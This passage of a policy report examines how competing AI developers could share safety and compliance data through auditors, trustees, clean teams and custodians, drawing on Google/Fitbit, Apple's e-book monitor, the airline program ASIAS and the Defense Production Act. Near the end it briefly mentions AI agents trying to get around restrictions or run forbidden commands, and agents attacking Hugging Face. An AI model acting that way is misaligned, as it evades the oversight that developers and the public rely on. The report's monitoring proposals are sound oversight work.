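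Statisticians use a version of the rule for this, the **pq rule**, where *q* is how closely outsiders can already estimate each contributor's figure. In this example, the total becomes unsafe once rivals can estimate the smaller developers' figures to within about 17 percent. A developer that rents chips to a competitor may know part of that competitor's figure exactly, so the auditor would have to allow for that too.

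Publishing several totals can reveal a single company's figure, even if each total would be safe on its own. Suppose an auditor publishes a total of 100 units for six developers, then a total of 88 for the five that have signed a safety agreement. Anyone can subtract to find that the sixth has 12. The same thing can happen over time, if the total rises by 15 units in a quarter when only one developer opened a data center. So the auditor has to check each new figure against those it has already published. Cryptographic methods can add up the companies' figures without showing them to the auditor, but competitors can still work out a company's figure by subtracting from the published totals.

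### What can be published about six companies

Some of the protections in the Agri Stats judgment would do little for frontier AI. Hiding participants' names doesn't help much when everyone knows who the leading developers are. Dividing six companies into four groups would leave one or two in each, so a group's average would either be a single company's figure or let two companies calculate each other's. Rankings would be worse, because each developer could learn from them whether it could slow down without falling behind.

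An exact, current total of computing capacity is also too risky to publish if one or two developers dominate it. A range is safer. If the auditor described the 88 units in the earlier example as "between 75 and 100", the second group could conclude only that the largest used at most 70, which is 40 percent too high, compared with 16 percent when the exact total is published. The auditor should choose the ranges before it sees the data. It should also publish rarely, because if the total moved into the next range soon after one company opened a data center, competitors would learn that the total had just passed 100.

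Delay works best for facts that no longer affect current decisions. The computation that developers used to train models they have since replaced is probably safe to include in a total after a year. Delay does less to protect figures on computing capacity, because companies keep chips for years and rivals can add newly announced purchases to an old figure. The Justice Department similarly says that information several months old may still be current if companies renew their contracts only once a year.

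Delaying safety information can also defeat the purpose of sharing it. An auditor who finds that a common safeguard doesn't work should send out a warning at once rather than wait a year.

A pass-or-fail result for each company is usually better than a total for checking compliance. The public can see whether each developer stayed within its limit, which a total may not show, and competitors learn less. If each developer may use up to 100 units for a training run, a pass shows only that the developer used no more than 100. The auditor could publish all the results on the same date each year so that their timing wouldn't reveal when a particular model was ready.

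A pass reveals more if developers are known to train right up to the limit, because competitors can then assume that each used nearly 100 units. The auditor should also avoid publishing results for many limits, since a series of yes-or-no answers can narrow down the true figure.

If one company fails a check, leaving out its name may not protect it, because each of the others can rule itself out. The company that failed also learns that all its rivals passed. It may be better to name the company publicly and report the size of the violation only to its board or a public authority. Customers would then know as much as competitors, who wouldn't learn how much computing the company had used. But under a pacing agreement, even revealing which company failed could serve the same purpose as AC-Treuhand's reports on quotas.

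## Google and Fitbit: a trustee who monitors for a competition authority

A trustee that sends its full reports to a public authority doesn't have to publish figures that rivals could use to work out each other's secrets. Competition authorities often require such a trustee when they approve a merger on conditions. The European Commission required one in December 2020, when it cleared Google's purchase of Fitbit, whose watches and wristbands record heart rate, exercise and sleep. The Commission feared, among other things, that Google would use this data to strengthen its lead in online advertising.

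### What Google promised

Under the commitments attached to the European Commission's *Case M.9660* (2020), Google may not use health data from Fitbit devices, or the locations they record during exercise, in its advertising business. This commitment covers users in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom for ten years, and the Commission can extend it by up to ten more. Google also promised to keep giving other companies' health apps free access to some of the data, if users consent, and to let rival watches work properly with Android phones.

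Google has to keep the health data in a separate store, which the European Commission (2020) called a "data silo". Before an engineer can open it, Google must review the request and record the engineer's name, role and reason. It must also confirm that the engineer doesn't work in a reporting line related to advertising. Google then logs who enters the store and which of its services can read the data.

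The trustee audits these records twice a year. Everyone in the access log must have an approval on file, and every approval must give a reason unrelated to advertising. This check can't identify people missing from the log, so the trustee also has to assess how Google produces the logs. The trustee can do much of this work without seeing users' heart-rate data. An AI auditor could similarly check who has copied a model's weights without opening them.

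Google promised to keep data from another part of the company, so the trustee, unlike METR, doesn't hold several rivals' secrets. The case is more useful for its rules on how to appoint, pay and control a trustee.

### From Google's proposal to the trustee's report

The commitments set out a procedure that neither Google nor the Commission could block for long:

1. Google had four weeks to propose one or more candidates, with the full terms of the mandate and an outline of a work plan.
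2. The Commission could approve or reject the candidates and change the mandate.
3. If it rejected them all, Google had a week to propose at least two more.
4. If it rejected those too, the Commission would nominate a trustee, and Google would have to appoint it.

Google also had to appoint the trustee before it completed the purchase, so it had a good reason to propose someone the Commission would accept. The European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* (2021) announced on January 13, 2021, that the Commission had approved the London branch of ING Bank. The commitments let the trustee rely on a technical expert for skills it lacks, which is useful because a bank isn't an obvious choice to inspect data systems.

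Google pays the trustee, but the payment terms must not impede the trustee's independence. Only the European Commission can give the trustee orders, though Google may ask the Commission to do so. The Commission's *Best Practice Guidelines* apply the same division between payment and control to merger trustees generally. Google must also cover the trustee's legal liabilities unless the trustee acts in bad faith or very carelessly, so the trustee has less reason to soften a report for fear of a lawsuit.

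The trustee has "full and complete access" to any of Google's records, staff, premises and technical information that it reasonably needs. Google can refuse to hand over copies of documents if it would lose legal privilege by doing so, but it has no general right to withhold trade secrets. OpenAI kept such a right in its agreement with Apollo Research.

The trustee reports to the Commission every six months on whether Google is keeping its promises. If it has reasonable grounds to conclude that Google has broken one, it must report this promptly. It can also propose corrections directly to Google.

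### Who may read the reports

The Commission receives the full report, and Google receives a non-confidential copy at the same time. In Illinois's AI audits, by contrast, the developer gets the full report and the state gets a redacted one. Google's copy is non-confidential because the trustee may have heard from a competitor or received confidential material from the Commission. If AI auditors used the same system, they could remove anything from the developer's copy that would identify an employee who had reported a problem.

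The commitments provide no copy for the public or for Google's competitors. Third parties can ask the trustee what the commitments mean, but they have no right to learn whether Google has kept them.

The trustee may share its reports with Ireland's data protection authority, but only after the authority confirms in writing that it will protect confidential information. California's AI law lacks this precaution. The commitments also bind the trustee to the secrecy rules of EU merger law, which limit the purposes for which it can use what it learns.

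The trustee chooses the technical expert and Google pays. Google can object, but the Commission can overrule it. Only the trustee may instruct the expert. The commitments let the trustee show the expert confidential information but don't state a separate duty of secrecy for the expert, so a careful trustee would put one in the expert's contract.

Competitors get more access to the evidence if they have a dispute with Google. A watchmaker that believes Google has degraded its connection to Android phones can complain, and the trustee then has eight working days to propose a solution. If that fails, the watchmaker can go to arbitration. The arbitrators may restrict Google's confidential documents to themselves, the trustee, and the watchmaker's outside lawyers and experts. The watchmaker's managers might have to accept a ruling without seeing all the evidence for it.

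### Conflicts of interest

The model mandate for merger trustees, reprinted in the European Commission's *EU Competition Law* (2014), requires a trustee to disclose its current relationships with the merging companies. During the mandate, the trustee can't take a job, a board seat or other business from them if this might create a conflict of interest. If a conflict arises, the trustee must tell the Commission and resolve it at once, or the Commission may end the mandate. Members of the trustee's team can't work for the companies for a year after the mandate ends without the Commission's approval. The Commission can extend this period to three years, for example when a company's promises about its behavior last several years.

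These rules are enforceable because a court can annul a decision that relies on a trustee who wasn't independent. In 2004 the Commission allowed the French group Lagardère to buy a publishing business on condition that it resell most of it. Lagardère chose the investment company Wendel over a rival bidder, Éditions Odile Jacob, and the Commission approved Wendel after reading a trustee's report. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment of that approval in 2012 because the trustee was not independent. Agence Europe's *Confirmation of Lagardère/VUP merger ruling* identifies the trustee as the head of an auditing firm whom Lagardère had designated.

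The model mandate's conflict rules mostly cover the trustee's ties to the merging companies. It leaves the companies and the trustee to add rules about other conflicts, such as a relationship with a possible buyer. A shared AI auditor would need much broader rules, because its work for OpenAI could be a bigger problem for Google than any tie between the auditor and Google.

### Clean teams in merger reviews

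Companies that plan to merge have a related problem before anyone appoints a trustee. They remain competitors until the deal closes, but they need to know how much the combined business would save and whether it would be worth the price. A clean team, usually made up of outside consultants and sometimes a few employees, can analyze both companies' data for them.

Suppose two software companies want to know how many customers they have in common. Each gives its customer list to the clean team, which compares them and reports that 30 percent of the customers are on both lists. Before any manager sees the report, lawyers check that it doesn't reveal a customer's name or price. If the deal collapses, the team's members may have to stay out of competing roles for a while because they can't unlearn what they read.

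The precautions matter even when the companies intend to merge. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal too early. Part of the case was that Altice had received detailed commercial information about PT Portugal without adequate safeguards.

An authority reviewing a merger may also have to protect competitors' data from the merging companies, whose economists may need to test an analysis that uses it. The European Commission has guidelines for data rooms, where a few outside advisers can work with such data under supervision and take away only what officials have cleared.

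AI developers could use a clean team to find out whether the same attack defeats two companies' safeguards. The team would see both sets of test results and tell each company only how to fix its own model. In a merger, a clean team is needed only briefly, because the deal either goes through and ends the need for secrecy or fails and ends the project. AI developers would remain rivals, so an employee on their clean team could never safely return to product work, and outsiders would suit the job better. Unlike a monitoring trustee, a clean team works for the companies and doesn't report to an authority, so it can help them cooperate but can't show the public that they follow a rule.

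### The monitor Apple didn't want

Unlike Google, which accepted a trustee to get its merger approved, Apple had one forced on it after losing a trial. In 2013 a federal court in New York found that Apple had violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by helping five large publishers raise e-book prices. Judge Denise Cote ordered Apple to improve its antitrust policies and training, and appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to review them. The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple nominated him. Apple could object to their choice but couldn't propose its own candidate without their agreement.

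Apple and Bromwich were soon arguing about access. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015) recounts that Bromwich asked to interview directors within six days of his appointment, although his task was to assess Apple's policies as they stood after 90 days. He said he understood that the judge wanted him to start quickly. When Apple's outside lawyers resisted, he tried to bypass them by writing directly to Apple's chief executive and board. The Justice Department told the appeals court that Apple had resisted and delayed his requests.

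Apple and Bromwich also argued about his fees. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15 percent administrative fee, and billed more than $138,000 for his first two weeks. When Apple called the rate unreasonable, he questioned whether it had any right to object, because the plaintiffs approved his fees.

In January 2014 Cote refused to suspend the monitoring or remove Bromwich. She noted in her *United States v. Apple* opinion that Apple already had a procedure for settling disputes with him. But she confirmed that employees could have a lawyer present at interviews, and she had earlier dropped a plan to meet Bromwich privately every month. A mediator helped the parties agree on a lower rate of $1,000 an hour.

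A month later, an appeals panel let the monitoring continue but interpreted its scope narrowly. Bromwich could assess whether Apple had suitable compliance programs and whether it explained them to its staff, but he could not investigate whether the staff were obeying antitrust law. He could demand only the documents and interviews he needed for that assessment.

In May 2015 the Second Circuit upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich, but it criticized him for submitting a statement together with the plaintiffs' brief and described the fee arrangement as "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". His pay was no reason to disqualify him, however, because any replacement would also have had to be paid. Judge Jesse Furman added that Apple had largely ignored the dispute procedure, which required it to raise objections within ten days, and had let its grievances build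 up. Bromwich delivered his fourth report that October (Cote, 2015, *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*).

Most of these arguments were avoidable. An AI auditor's mandate should fix the starting date, the fees and the person who settles disputes before the auditor arrives. Its scope needs even more care, because an auditor with a mandate as narrow as Bromwich's could approve a developer's excellent safety policies without finding out whether anyone follows them.

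### Whether company-paid trustees find breaches

A trustee whom the company proposes and pays has a reason to be lenient. But the trustee also needs the authority's approval, which discourages leniency, especially in firms that do this work repeatedly. Forvis Mazars' *Divestiture Commitments under the EU Merger Regulation* (2025) advertises the firm's experience as a monitoring trustee in more than 100 cases. A firm with that much business has a lot to lose if the Commission stops trusting it.

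There is little direct evidence on merger trustees. Davidson (2018), a former FTC attorney who worked on merger remedies, considers them generally quicker, cheaper and more effective than having the agency resolve problems itself. That opinion is informed, but it comes from someone who worked on the policy, and it isn't a count of the breaches trustees found and missed. Outsiders can't make such a count for Google because they can't read the trustee's reports.

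The evidence is better for a related kind of monitor, which American prosecutors require some companies to hire after misconduct. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied 193 Justice Department agreements not to prosecute listed companies, or to postpone prosecution. About a third required a monitor. Companies with one committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than the others while the monitor was there, or roughly 8 to 12 fewer for a typical company in the sample. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

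The study counts only violations that became known, so it can't directly show how many breaches monitors detect. Fewer recorded violations could mean that companies behaved better or that they hid more. The researchers tested whether regulators paid less attention to monitored companies, and found no drop in environmental inspections. They also found that monitored companies became less innovative, judging by their patents, and did not recover afterwards. An AI developer would certainly raise this as an objection to monitoring.

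Monitors sometimes report things their clients would rather hide. Gallo and colleagues warn that companies risk further penalties if a monitor uncovers new violations. They cite the bank Standard Chartered, which New York's financial regulator fined $300 million in 2014. The same regulator will supervise frontier AI developers under the RAISE Act.

Australia's competition authority, the ACCC, rejected a similar promise from Google in December 2020 because it wasn't satisfied that anyone could effectively monitor and enforce such a long commitment in so complex an industry. Google's draft had included a trustee whom the ACCC would approve, but this was evidently not enough. Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* notes that Google's promise was the first "data silo" the Commission had accepted, and that it needs constant monitoring,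 unlike a remedy that permanently changes the market's structure.

AI safety rules also govern ongoing behavior, so they would need ongoing checks. If the American results carry over, a developer's compliance could slip soon after its auditor leaves, which is a reason to prefer permanent access over occasional visits.

### What AI developers could borrow

AI developers could adopt and publish a written mandate without any new law. They could also ask an authority to approve their auditors, though the White House accord doesn't require it. The authority would have to be willing, and it would need people who can tell a good AI evaluator from a bad one.

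Two versions of each report would help as well. The authority's version could describe an unreleased model, and the company's could leave out its employees' complaints. But if developers will follow a rule only when their rivals do, they will also want to know whether those rivals complied. They would need a third version, perhaps just a yearly statement that the company had complied.

The Commission's model commitments also cover a merged company that has to keep supplying a business it sold. The company must use strict firewalls to keep sensitive information, such as the buyer's product roadmaps, inside the unit that provides the supplies. Google is in a similar position because it rents computing capacity to Anthropic. A trustee could check that the staff who handle Anthropic's orders don't discuss them with the team that builds Gemini.

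The Commission's power over Google is much harder to copy. Its approval of the merger depends on Google keeping the data separate, and lapses if Google doesn't. If Google obstructs the trustee, the Commission can revoke the approval and impose fines. Apple likewise had to obey a court order. An AI company that hired an auditor voluntarily could end the contract after a bad report, and the auditor could do little except resign in public.

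European law offers a possible way around this. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can make a developer's commitments legally binding if the developer offers them during talks about a systemic risk. The article doesn't mention trustees, but a developer could offer to accept one. This would work for promises that each company makes about its own models. A joint promise to slow down would still have to comply with Article 101 TFEU, even with a good trustee.

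## Airline safety data held by MITRE

Google's trustee must tell the European Commission about any breach it finds. American airlines share their safety data on nearly the opposite understanding, that nobody will use it to punish them. The data's custodian is MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government. MITRE holds it for the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started in 2007 to find hazards before they cause crashes.

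### From seven airlines to almost all of them

ASIAS traces its history to two crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people. A White House commission then told the FAA to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 percent within ten years. The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which reported an 83 percent fall by 2007. Few crashes were left to learn from, so the next step was to study flights that had gone slightly wrong.

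Seven airlines signed the first agreements. By 2013 ASIAS had 44 airlines, which operated 95 percent of flights by the larger commercial carriers, according to the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) put coverage at 99 percent. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, counted more than 250 participants in 2024, but only 45 were airlines. ASIAS can draw on digital aircraft data from more than 32 million flights, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

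The FAA pays for the program, according to the National Business Aviation Association's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017). MITRE therefore doesn't depend on fees from the airlines whose data it holds, though it depends on their willingness to keep sending data.

### What an airline submits

Airlines submit two main kinds of confidential data. One comes from recorders on the aircraft, which log how each flight was flown. The other consists of reports in which pilots and other staff describe mistakes and hazards, including their own violations. The data then go through several steps:

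1. The airline sends its data to MITRE under a written agreement on storage, use and disclosure.
2. MITRE sorts the staff reports into common categories, because airlines classify the same event differently, and combines the airlines' data with radar, weather and airport records.
3. A joint body of government and industry decides which hazards to study.
4. MITRE gives the results to safety teams, which propose changes that airlines can adopt voluntarily.

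Official accounts differ on who removes identifying information from the data. In 2013 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that airlines removed anything identifying the crew or the company before submitting data. The NTSB says MITRE removes identities from the data it receives. Either way, MITRE must be able to tell which data belong to which airline, since it shows each airline its own results.

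Removing names also protects less once MITRE combines records. Since 2015 the participants have let it match different data about the same flight. To match a pilot's report to a radar track, MITRE has to identify the flight, and anyone who knows the flight can usually find the airline. Airlines therefore have to trust MITRE's access controls as well as its anonymization. In 2013 the inspector general examined the FAA's procedures for approving access and found no deficiencies.

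MITRE can't make an airline send complete data. In 2013 only 24 of the 44 airlines supplied flight-recorder data, which covered about 41 percent of the larger carriers' flights. One airline captured only 60 to 75 percent of its recordings each month because it lacked the maintenance staff to download them. Agri Stats demanded full data from every plant and audited them, but MITRE could only ask for improvements.

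### Comparing an airline with the industry

Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their own safety record with an average for similar carriers. An airline might find that 12 of every 10,000 of its landings followed an unusually fast approach, against an average of 7, which would give it a reason to look at its training. It can't see which airline did best or open another airline's data.

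This resembles an Agri Stats report in form, but the figures give an airline no reason to raise fares. They also reveal little about its plans, since airlines publish their schedules months ahead. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, told the NTSB that it reviewed ASIAS data monthly but that its own submissions took three to six months to appear. That delay does little harm when the aim is to improve training.

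### Who approves a study and who sees the data

Until 2024, the ASIAS Executive Board approved every study. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. The U.S. Aerospace Safety Team, which has one chair from government and one from industry, has since taken over. A working group first examines a possible hazard, and a second team decides whether to enter it in a national register and pursue it further, according to ASIAS.

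| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| MITRE | The data that airlines submit |
| An airline | Its own data and averages for similar airlines |
| FAA staff with special accounts, about 70 in 2013 | Confidential parts of the system, for approved work |
| Most FAA inspectors | Public data and selected findings |
| The NTSB | Data related to a particular airline accident, if the program's board agrees |
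| The public | Approved findings that don't identify an airline |

The FAA learns some of what happens at each airline because its representatives sit with managers and union officials on the committees that review the airline's staff reports. But an inspector assigned to Delta would normally learn little from ASIAS about problems that other airlines had with the same aircraft.

In the 2013 audit, 74 percent of surveyed inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS said that national trends from the confidential data would improve oversight. The FAA replied that airlines had never supplied the data for use in surveillance. This is a good reason to keep inspectors from searching a particular airline's records, but a weak reason to withhold a national average. The FAA agreed in 2013 to provide trends with identities removed, but in 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that inspectors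 still didn't have the trends.

### The promise not to punish

The promises of secrecy and leniency rest on different rules. For secrecy, Section 40123 of Title 49 of the US Code lets the FAA withhold safety information that people provide voluntarily, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, if the agency first issues an order explaining why. The FAA's *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information As Protected* (2023) is such an order for staff reports. In August 2025 the agency proposed another for the new safety team's register, studies and minutes, and has since finalized it, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*.

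Protection from punishment comes from rules other than section 40123. Once the review committee accepts a staff report, nobody may use it to discipline an employee. The committee can accept a report of a violation only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve gross negligence, and it rejects reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. An FAA regulation (14 CFR 13.401) bars enforcement based on flight-recorder data from approved programs, except for criminal or deliberate acts. ASIAS promises more broadly in its guiding principles not to use information punitively, but that promise depends on the participants' agreements.

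The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) excludes from its secrecy protections information about crimes, falsification, and reckless or knowing violations. It also excludes information that shows "a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". That phrase is vague enough to worry a cautious airline, because many honest mistakes could fit it.

### The parallel runways at Denver

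One of the program's clearest results concerns Denver's parallel runways 16L and 16R. Planes approaching one runway were setting off collision alarms in planes approaching the other. These alarms tell pilots to climb or descend at once, which can force them to abandon the approach when they are so close to landing.

An airline's recorders capture only the alarms in its own planes, so no single airline could see how common the problem was. ASIAS could combine data from many airlines with radar tracks. In 2022 it analyzed the collision risk for a team from the FAA and the industry. The analysis led directly to a new approach to runway 16R, angled 3 degrees from the usual path.

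A small angle between the two paths helps. If they meet at the runway, a plane five nautical miles away on the angled path is about 1,600 feet to the side of the usual path. The gap shrinks as the plane gets closer, but by then the pilots have had longer to see each other.

Nobody needed to name or blame an airline, because the problem was in an approach path that they all used. Pooling data anonymously works best for hazards like this. Even so, the new approach came only after about a decade of work on the problem.

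ASIAS's overall effect on flight safety is harder to judge. The 83 percent fall in the fatal accident rate came before the program began. In 2013 the inspector general attributed 5 of the safety team's 76 improvements since 2007 to confidential ASIAS data, while the FAA credited the program with helping to produce 16 major initiatives. Either figure suggests that the program is useful but is not the main source of aviation safety.

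### What ASIAS missed near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Investigators later learned from ASIAS that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

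ASIAS had access to radar-based data on such encounters before the crash but did not actively monitor them. It had detected collision alarms farther from the airport. Nearer the airport, planes were too low to trigger the strongest alarms, and about half of the airliners using the airport didn't record the milder ones. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. PSA did, but it had no access to the radar-based data and had not identified a heightened risk of collision.

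The NTSB found that limited access to the data and limited use of them had kept industry and government from recognizing the danger. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because the FAA's own air traffic division had plenty of data and missed the danger too.

Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can ask ASIAS only for data related to a particular airline accident, and the program's board must approve both the request and any publication. That gives airlines and the FAA a say over evidence that might embarrass them. ASIAS provided summaries after the collision. When NTSB investigators wanted more detail, they had to ask the FAA's air traffic division, which declined, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

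The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters and publish a database of them all. This seems right, because the government already collects radar data and airlines can't stop it by withdrawing their cooperation. Pilots' reports of their own mistakes need more protection, because pilots can choose to stop writing them.

The investigation also found that helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures after finding out. It wouldn't have learned this from an industry-wide average, so a custodian also needs a way to warn the particular company that can fix a problem.

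Official reviewers have also criticized the program's slow progress towards predicting accidents. In 2013 the FAA had plans to improve prediction through 2018. By 2021 the agency didn't expect to fully integrate that ability until 2025. ASIAS says it began developing a modernized system in 2025. The inspector general also found in 2021 that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

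### A custodian for AI safety data

AI developers could copy the airlines' routine data collection. A flight recorder captures even events that nobody thought worth reporting, whereas the Frontier Model Forum receives the warnings its members choose to send. Developers could regularly send a custodian records of how often their AI agents tried to get around a restriction and whether the monitoring system detected the attempts. Reporting these as rates per million tasks, as PSA reports safety events per 10,000 flights, would keep the number of tasks out of any comparison the custodian published.

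Comparing AI developers would be much riskier than comparing airlines, because removing names hides little when there are only about six developers. AI incidents are also easier to recognize. A fast approach to Denver could have involved any of a dozen airlines, but an anonymous account of hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face would have pointed to OpenAI almost immediately. An AI custodian would do better to circulate a test for the weakness behind an incident and give each developer its own results privately.

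AI also lacks settled measures. Altitude and speed mean the same thing at every airline, yet the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Two AI developers might disagree about whether an agent misbehaved if it tried a forbidden command and then stopped. If only one of them counted such attempts, that developer would look less safe for being more honest. The custodian would have to agree on definitions with the developers before making any comparisons.

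The promise of no punishment works fairly well for reporting AI hazards but badly for checking compliance. An engineer who accidentally left a test environment open to the internet should be able to say so without being fired, because other companies may be making the same mistake. But if Google exceeded an agreed limit on training, the other signatories would want someone to tell them or a public authority, and a custodian that had promised leniency couldn't do so without breaking that promise. Exceeding a limit is also more likely to be a company's decision than an employee's mistake, so there is less reason to forgive it.

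Aviation keeps voluntary data sharing separate from enforcement and mandatory reporting. Airlines share data with ASIAS voluntarily, but inspectors still enforce the rules, and air traffic controllers must report certain events. AI developers could likewise send hazard data to a custodian while an auditor or authority used its own access to check their compliance. Telling the custodian about an incident shouldn't excuse a company from reporting it under California's law or the EU's.

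The two channels would sometimes overlap, because a custodian looking for hazards might find evidence that a developer had deliberately broken a rule. The custodian's agreement with the developers should specify what happens then. For example, it could give the developer a few days to report the violation before the custodian told the authority. Developers would know these terms before they sent any data, and their engineers could still report honest mistakes safely.

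## The Defense Production Act: rivals cooperating under government supervision

Airlines send their data to MITRE separately, and each decides for itself what to do about the results, but American law also lets competitors plan together if the government sponsors and supervises the plan. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the President to arrange "voluntary agreements" among companies to help with national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The FTC gives the example of an agreement to make ships available to the military in an emergency.

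### From a presidential finding to a working agreement

Section 708, as printed in the U.S. Code, sets out a long procedure:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The President can delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, the agreement's sponsor.
2. The sponsor consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any companies. The Attorney General must also approve the approach.
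3. The companies develop the agreement at meetings that the sponsor chairs and that the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman, or their delegates, attend. The sponsor announces each meeting a week ahead, admits the public unless the law allows a closed meeting, and has a verbatim transcript made.
4. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must find that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement, or with none.
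5. Once the agreement is in force, a federal employee attends every meeting to carry it out. The companies keep records, which the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC can inspect.
6. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials repeat their certification and finding.

A company that relies on the defense in court must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement, that it followed the rules, and that the government authorized and "actively supervised" the arrangement. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

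This defense is much stronger protection than a business review letter because it works against state antitrust claims and private plaintiffs as well as federal prosecutors. A company can also defend itself against a breach of contract claim if emergency action under the agreement was the main cause of the breach. But the company can still be sued, and it could spend years in court proving that it qualified for the defense.

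The exact scope of the protection is unclear. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* found no published court decisions on it. It also found no reports of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement, probably because officials settle their differences while drafting. It is therefore hard to say how strict the test in the fourth step is.

Section 708 is in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among four provisions of the Act with no expiry date. Most of the Act's other powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Act's definition of national defense isn't among the four provisions, so if the rest lapsed, section 708 would remain without a definition of its main term.

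President Trump has authorized the exemption twice in his second term, for nuclear fuel and for munitions. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the munitions exemption would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

### What FEMA's pandemic agreement protected

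The best-documented recent example comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In May 2020, it began work on an agreement to help companies make and distribute scarce medical supplies. FEMA published the *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) on August 17, fourteen weeks after announcing the first public meeting.

Companies joined by invitation. They could not exchange information widely in the main committee and had to do so in smaller groups under separate "plans of action". Each plan needed its own finding from the Attorney General. The Federal Register (2021) printed four of these plans, for test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases.

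The 2020 agreement used the term "competitively sensitive information" without defining it. The plan for test kits defined it as business, financial, scientific and technical information that the owner had taken reasonable measures to keep from the public or competitors. Examples included prices, customer lists, forecasts, inventories, costs, production capacity and how much of that capacity a company was using. The definition excluded information that was already public or that FEMA had lawfully obtained elsewhere.

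This definition is close to the legal test for a trade secret, and it puts production methods and price lists in the same category. That's convenient for a company deciding what to mark as confidential, but it doesn't quite match the concern of competition law. If a company failed to protect its capacity figures, they might fall outside the definition, but a rival could still use them to decide whether to raise its prices.

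FEMA received the raw data and decided who else needed it:

| Recipient | What FEMA could share |
|---|---|
| FEMA's staff, contractors and advisers | The data that companies submitted |
| Other companies in the group | Combined figures without names where possible, and more detail only if they needed it |
| White House officials and state governors | Restricted reports, by county where possible |
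| The public | Fully combined figures without names, by state or larger area |

The Justice Department and the FTC had to approve any disclosure to the last three groups. A company could ask FEMA to withhold its data from the other participants, and FEMA promised to respect reasonable requests "to the greatest extent possible". The plan uses that phrase throughout, so companies had a strong promise that their data would be handled carefully, but they could not veto its disclosure.

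FEMA could ask competitors to exchange sensitive data directly only if there was a serious shortage and sending the data through the agency would be impractical or would threaten the work. The Justice Department and the FTC could review and audit the safeguards. Recipients could use the data only for the plan and had to guard against misuse, for example by setting up firewalls or tracking who used the data.

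The plan required combined figures to be vague enough that nobody could infer which company they described. But unlike the Agri Stats judgment, it set no minimum number of contributors and no limit on any one company's share. Grouping figures by place doesn't hide a company that is the only supplier in a county. It would work even less well for AI, since a state might have only one large AI data center.

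The rules for leaving also gave rivals' secrets only partial protection. A departing company had to delete the sensitive data it had received, except for anything covered by the record-keeping rules, which required participants to keep documents containing shared information for five years. A company might therefore have to keep a rival's figures long after it had stopped cooperating, though it couldn't use them for anything else.

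### What happened in practice

In December 2020, FEMA announced that it had held a series of web conferences to carry out the agreement (FEMA 2020), and FEMA (2021) records two half-hour meetings the following autumn. In February 2022, the agency published another plan, this one for healthcare supply chains (FEMA 2022). The agreement was due to end on August 17, 2025, unless officials ended it earlier or extended it.

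The meeting notices don't show whether any hospital got its supplies sooner. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress thought FEMA was not equipped to use the Act's powers on its own or coordinate other agencies' use of them. FEMA itself said that it may have had too few trained staff, which may have confused other agencies. These criticisms give some reason to doubt FEMA's ability to manage such work, but they concern its use of the whole Act during the pandemic, not this agreement in particular.

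A government sponsor of AI checks would have a similar problem. If its officials didn't understand training runs well enough to supervise the companies, the companies could lose their defense for lack of active supervision.

### A separate law for oil emergencies

Congress dealt with oil companies differently. The International Energy Agency, which industrialized countries founded after the oil embargo of 1973–74, coordinates its members' response to shortages. It needs help from competing oil companies, which know where the oil is and can redirect it.

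*42 USC 6272* has been the only route to antitrust immunity for this work since March 1976. The Secretary of Energy sets the procedures with the Attorney General's approval, after both have consulted the FTC and the Secretary of State. The supervision is much like that under section 708, but the law has a single purpose, so nobody has to argue that sharing oil with a country such as Japan is part of American national defense.

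Congress could write a similar law for AI that names the safety limits companies may agree on and the information they may share. The Secretary of State's role would also be useful if American developers had to coordinate with foreign ones.

### AI and the Act so far

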